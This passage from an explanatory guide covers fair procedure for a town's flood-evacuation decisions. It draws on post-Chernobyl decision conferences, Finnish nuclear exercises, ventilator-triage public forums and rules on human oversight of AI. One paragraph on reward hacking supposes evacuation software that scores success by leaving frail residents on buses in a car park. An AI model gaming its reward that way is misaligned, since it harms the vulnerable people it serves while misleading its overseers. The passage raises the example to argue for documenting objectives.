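| Revision and appeal | People can challenge the decision, and the authority can change it | A care home shows that its oxygen supply depends on mains power, and the town moves it up the list. |
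| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the authority meets the other three conditions | A county inspector checks the rule every year and can suspend it. |

"Fair-minded" here means willing to cooperate on terms that people can justify to each other.

The central premise of accountability for reasonableness is that people agree more easily on a fair process than on principles, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of health-care commissioners in England. This is plausible only while nobody knows which plan the process will select, so the town has another reason to choose its decision rule before it sees the scores.

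An authority may keep public support without meeting every condition. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* examined an Israeli committee that helps decide which health technologies the public system covers. The law does not require the committee to publish its decisions or reasons, yet public discussion showed stable support for its authority, mainly because people saw it as professional and transparent. This evidence concerns general public opinion, and patients who were refused a treatment may see the committee differently.

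### When a fair procedure gives an unjust result

A town's officials could meet all four conditions, publishing their reasons and listening carefully to every appeal, and still abandon the people with the strongest claim to help.

The usual reply separates whether a decision is right from whether it is legitimate. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* calls a decision *right* if it is morally correct, and *legitimate* if it comes from a person or procedure whose authority people should accept. Someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial and still think the jury got it wrong. Similarly, a resident can accept the town's authority over the buses and still campaign to change the rule.

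The reply is weaker for a flood than for a trial, because an appeal can free a wrongly convicted prisoner but can't help a resident who has drowned. The town should therefore hear appeals against the rule before the flood season. It also needs limits that no procedure can override. In the ventilator disputes, for example, anti-discrimination law ruled out some criteria however carefully a state had chosen them.

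The relevance condition may not provide those limits, because people can disagree about who is fair-minded. An official could dismiss a persistent critic as unreasonable. The people who wrote the evacuation rule should therefore not decide which objections to it are relevant.

### The decision conferences after Chernobyl

In a *decision conference*, the people responsible for a decision spend a day or two with a facilitator while an analyst builds a model of their objectives. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union faced public protests over its proposed recovery strategy and invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to organise a review. The review included five decision conferences, which *Nuclear Emergency Decision Support* (Argyris and French, 2017) describes and re-analyses. Many government stakeholders took part, but the public did not.

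The conferences compared four strategies that involved different levels of relocation. In the table, scores run from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Strategy | Fatal cancers averted | Hereditary cancers averted | Stress | Acceptability in the affected region | Acceptability in the USSR | Cost (cheapest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 260 | 80 | 80 | 25 | 1.2 |
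| 3 | 650 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 380 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 75 | 1.0 |

The main change was to add stress and political acceptability to the list of objectives. Conventional cost-benefit analysis left both out, but the conferences showed that they had strongly influenced decisions in the affected areas. With the participants' values, strategies 1 and 2 could not rank first whatever weight was given to cost, and strategy 4 could do so only if cost mattered far more than everything else. The participants could therefore favour strategy 3 without first agreeing how many roubles to spend to prevent a death.

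However, strategy 3 averts 2,550 fewer fatal cancers than strategy 1, and its advantage depends largely on the scores for stress and acceptability. The participants set those scores by judgment, and residents of the affected region were not there to say how acceptable each strategy was to them. Argyris and French repeated the analysis with weaker assumptions about people's preferences and some uncertainty about the outcomes, and strategy 2 then remained a candidate alongside strategy 3. Strategy 2 averts 1,050 more fatal cancers than strategy 3 and is fairly acceptable in the region, but it is unpopular in the country as a whole. The choice between them may depend partly on whether regional or national approval matters more.

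Argyris and French also report from experience that insisting on exact answers to contentious trade-offs increases discord in a group and makes the result less credible. They prefer to work with ranges and give politicians a shortlist. A result that satisfies everyone in the group may still fail outside it. In Britain, a national exercise led to a decision to bury nuclear waste deep underground, but local decision-making then stalled the project.

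### Two nuclear exercises in Finland

*RODOS and decision conferencing on early phase protective actions in Finland* (Hämäläinen, Sinkko and colleagues, 1998) describes tests of shorter decision conferences in 1997. RODOS is European software that predicts radiation doses and the effects of protective measures. Most participants worked for STUK, the Finnish radiation authority, or for power companies, and nobody represented the public.

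The first exercise was based on a hypothetical release from the Loviisa plant, east of Helsinki. A small group of current and former STUK staff considered the most drastic response possible, evacuating Helsinki, and listed everything that would matter in that decision. A second group of seven, which included a psychologist, then revised the list. They counted children's thyroid cancers by cases instead of deaths and split the psychological and social effects into two attributes. Their other attributes included deaths among rescue workers, deaths from traffic accidents and disrupted medical care, feasibility, cost and political effects.

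Three members of the second group gave weights, and two of the three sets favoured a strategy that would evacuate 845,000 people, including most of Helsinki. The third favoured evacuating 5,700. The organisers estimated that the stricter strategy would cost about 10 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) for each cancer death averted, compared with an internationally recommended range of 0.05 to 1.8 million. The group barely discussed the results, so it is unclear whether anyone would have recommended evacuating Helsinki.

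The second exercise, about a release from the Olkiluoto plant, had a very different result. Three participants and two people from the software project filled in a questionnaire about their weights. The weight on cancers other than thyroid cancer ranged from 0.19 to 0.61, and the weight on cost from 0.03 to 0.33. The same strategy still came first under all five sets of weights, though it tied with another under two of them.

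This happened because the leading strategies hardly differed on the attributes that people disagreed about. The top-ranked strategy sheltered 56,200 people and gave iodine tablets to about a million. Another strategy that ranked close behind sheltered the same people but gave tablets to only 88,500. In the model, the extra tablets prevented almost no additional cancers and added no cost. The two strategies differed mainly in their political and social effects, which the participants had scored together. When the group considered only the worst case, evacuating the nearby city of Rauma ranked first, so the agreement also depended on how people treated uncertainty.

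People can therefore agree on a plan without agreeing on values if the plans are similar on the disputed attributes, as at Olkiluoto, or if one plan ranks first under nearly all reasonable weights, as strategy 3 did in the original Chernobyl analysis. The flood town is more like Loviisa, because its plans differ greatly on the attributes the groups dispute. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggested looking for a new strategy between the two favourites at Loviisa. The flood town's groups might likewise make more progress by looking for a better plan than by trying to bring their weights closer together.

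### Public forums on scarce ventilators

Discussions among members of the public can uncover concerns that officials miss. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) reports on 15 discussions in Maryland, where 324 members of the public and health-related professionals considered who should get a ventilator if an influenza pandemic caused a shortage. The paper concludes that the values of the public and front-line clinicians sometimes differ from expert guidance in important ways.

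An earlier pilot took place in an affluent suburb and an inner-city neighbourhood. In *The Community Speaks*, Daugherty Biddison and colleagues (2014) found that people's ethical views depended heavily on their experience of living in those places. Krisberg (2014) reported on the public-health blog The Pump Handle that both groups considered principles such as giving priority to those most likely to survive, but neither thought any single principle would be adequate. The team's later proposal for Maryland, set out in *Too Many Patients* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018), combines a basic score with modifications for particular considerations. So the groups' doubts about relying on one principle are at least compatible with a usable rule.

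The Maryland results may not apply elsewhere. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in Central Texas (*Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*). Participants read background material, heard an expert presentation and discussed the problem in moderated groups of four to seven. They talked about family as a central consideration more readily than people in Maryland had. A town facing a flood that copied Maryland's rule could miss something its own residents care about, such as keeping a disabled person and her carer on the same bus.

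Discussion can also make people less certain. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* describes Canadian town halls on intensive care, where one participant who had started with clear opinions reported "how completely confused I am now". A person who discovers that a choice is hard may understand it better than before, but this uncertainty means planners shouldn't expect a forum to produce a precise weight.

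The way experts present the problem can influence what participants conclude. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* describes forums in Quebec and Ontario whose organisers had experts from the two provinces agree on similar content and an outside organisation lead the discussions. The organisers encouraged consensus without forcing it. The participants were diverse but not a statistically representative sample, which is another reason to treat a forum's conclusions as advice rather than a vote.

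### Before the flood

The town should name one person to make the final decision, and a deputy in case that person can't be reached. *Facilitated Workshop* (Sinkko, Ammann and colleagues, 2008), a guide for nuclear planners, advises discussing at the start of a workshop who will decide, who will use the results and how the organisers will publish them. Otherwise, residents may think they are choosing a plan when they are only giving advice.

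The town also needs a default for when the groups run out of time, because delay rules out the slower plans. If a plan has to finish before the water arrives, Corridor is no longer possible once less than 14 hours remain. Phased drops out below 10.4 hours and Assisted-first below 10, leaving only Fast. The emergency managers, who prefer Fast, could therefore secure it by prolonging the meeting.

A deadline removes this advantage. If drivers need two hours' notice, the groups must decide at least 16 hours before the water is due, while all four plans are still possible. If they don't, the manager starts Phased, which would still finish more than three hours early. The town must also announce whether a majority can replace Phased as the default. The managers and the hospital both prefer Fast, so a majority rule would let them impose Fast on the care organisations. If changing the default requires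 everyone's consent, Phased will probably remain the plan, because every other plan leaves one group with a score of only 25.

The default should be simple enough to practise. Hämäläinen and colleagues cite research showing that people under time pressure tend not to follow unfamiliar procedures. They also point out that officials hardly have time to model a decision in the first hours of a nuclear accident, so they have to rely on action levels they studied beforehand.

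Finally, the town should list the permitted overrides, separating responses to new facts from changes of priority. A dispatcher who learns that a bridge has flooded must be able to reroute a bus immediately. Moving buses from the care homes to the hospital because the hospital now seems more important is a value judgment, so it should require approval from both the named decision-maker and a second official. These officials should be able to lower floors only in the order the town agreed beforehand. An override of priorities should expire after an hour unless both officials renew it, so that a decision made in a panic doesn't last all night.

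### When an official changes priorities in plain language

These controls are easy to bypass if an official can type an instruction into the software. VORTEX only adjusted an existing reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes the whole reward for a racing game, including the weights, from a goal stated in English, so the person who states the goal doesn't have to choose any numbers.

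A racing game doesn't show how officials would behave in a disaster, but the same mechanism would be risky in the flood town. For example, an official might type "give a bit more priority to people who need help" while the software is using the emergency managers' weights. The table compares two ways the software might interpret this request, keeping the other two weights in the same proportion to each other.

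| | Before | Small increase | Larger increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on residents who need help | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Residents worth one hour of evacuation | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| Score of Fast | 65.0 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Score of Assisted-first | 60.0 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| Plan chosen | Fast | Fast | Assisted-first |

Both increases are reasonable interpretations of "a bit more". The smaller one changes nothing. With the larger one, 200 more residents leave in time, but the evacuation takes four hours longer and the hospital loses its road access ten hours sooner. The official never mentioned the hospital and may not realise that the instruction affects it. The word "slightly" had a similarly large effect in VORTEX.

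Plain-language instructions are still useful, because a manager in an emergency can describe a concern faster than she can calculate a weight. The software should treat her instruction as a proposal. It should show the old and new exchange rates and how the plan's result on each attribute would change, then wait for the two authorised officials to confirm. It should also show when the new weights leave the plan unchanged, so that nobody wrongly believes they have helped people.

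### A log and a record of the reward

The log should contain every change to the reward function, including changes that someone proposed but didn't confirm. Each entry should record the time, the person's name, the exact words of the instruction, the old and new weights, the reason, and the plan before and after the change. Without the exact words, nobody can tell whether the official made a poor choice or the software misinterpreted a good one.

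Reviewers can also use a log to find safety margins that have been added on top of one another. Hämäläinen and colleagues warn that each group may add its own margin to results it receives from another group. If the forecasters, the emergency managers and the mayor's office each raise the expected water depth by 20%, they end up planning for a flood 73% deeper than the original forecast (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). They can avoid this by passing on the original figure and listing each margin separately.

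The log covers changes during the flood, but the town also needs a record of the choices it made while designing the system. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose a *Reward Report* for this, a document that explains what a learning system is built to maximise and that its designers update as the system changes. They discuss four kinds of design choice, which would raise these questions in the flood town:

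- **Time horizon.** Does the software stop counting when the water arrives, or when residents can safely go home?
- **Rewards.** Does a resident count as moved on boarding a bus, or only on reaching a bed and medical care?
- **Information.** Does the software know about people who need help but aren't on the town's register?
- **Several agents.** If separate systems direct the buses and the ambulances, does each allow for what the other will do?

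The second question concerns *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without achieving what its designers wanted. If boarding a bus counts as success, the software could get full marks by putting frail residents on a bus and leaving them in a car park. A written definition of success lets a nurse or carer notice the problem before the software does any harm. Gilbert and colleagues propose a way to document such choices, but documenting a reward function doesn't ensure that it is a good one.

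### Official rules on approval, explanation and appeal

Law or official policy already requires some of these safeguards in some places. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it dispatches emergency first responders or sets their priorities. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the people overseeing such software must be able to disregard its output, reverse it or stop the system. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the software's role. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every dispatch, and software that only ranks evacuation plans might not count as high-risk.

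In the United States, an Office of Management and Budget memorandum of April 2025 (M-25-21) requires federal agencies to provide human oversight for "high-impact" uses of AI and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind towns or counties, which would have to adopt similar rules themselves.

Human approval achieves little if the official has two minutes and sees only one total score. The software should show the two leading plans, their results on all three attributes, and the exchange rate that separates them. Appeals also need a time limit. During the flood, the town can hear quick appeals about factual errors, such as the software listing 10 residents at a care home that has 30. Appeals about priorities must be made before the flood or wait for the review.

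### After the flood

The review should compare the outcome for each group with the outcome predicted under the plan. Suppose half of the 400 residents who need help live in care homes and half in their own houses, and 290 left in time, as predicted under Phased. If 190 of them came from care homes and 100 from their own houses, then 95% of care home residents left in time but only 50% of those in their own houses. The total would still look like a success, as the count of evacuation zones did during the Eaton fire.

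The reviewers should also consider how much of the outcome was due to luck rather than the rule. If the hospital road stayed dry because the rain stopped early, that doesn't prove that road access deserved less weight. They can test the rule on many simulated floods, including some worse than the real one.

The town should then ask people about the weights again. Argyris and French point out that people's values may change after a nuclear accident as they adjust to new conditions, and the same could happen after a flood. It may be best to ask twice, within a few weeks and again several months later, because answers given soon after a disaster may reflect whatever went wrong most recently.

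When officials publish figures with their reasons, they should label each one as a best estimate or a cautious upper limit. Argyris and French warn that models designed to give cautious estimates for licensing a nuclear plant can greatly exaggerate the effects of an actual accident. After Chernobyl, the health effects of stress were of the same order as those of the radiation, so alarming people unnecessarily can harm them.

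People may also expect the next response to resemble the last one. Argyris and French note that the exclusion zone around Chernobyl was feasible partly because the area had only one substantial town, and a similar zone might be impossible elsewhere. If the flood town moved everyone this time because a neighbouring county lent it 20 buses, the town should tell residents this before they start to rely on those buses. If the review changes a weight, the town should publish which plan the new weights would have selected in the last flood, so that residents can see the effect of the change and object before the next flood.
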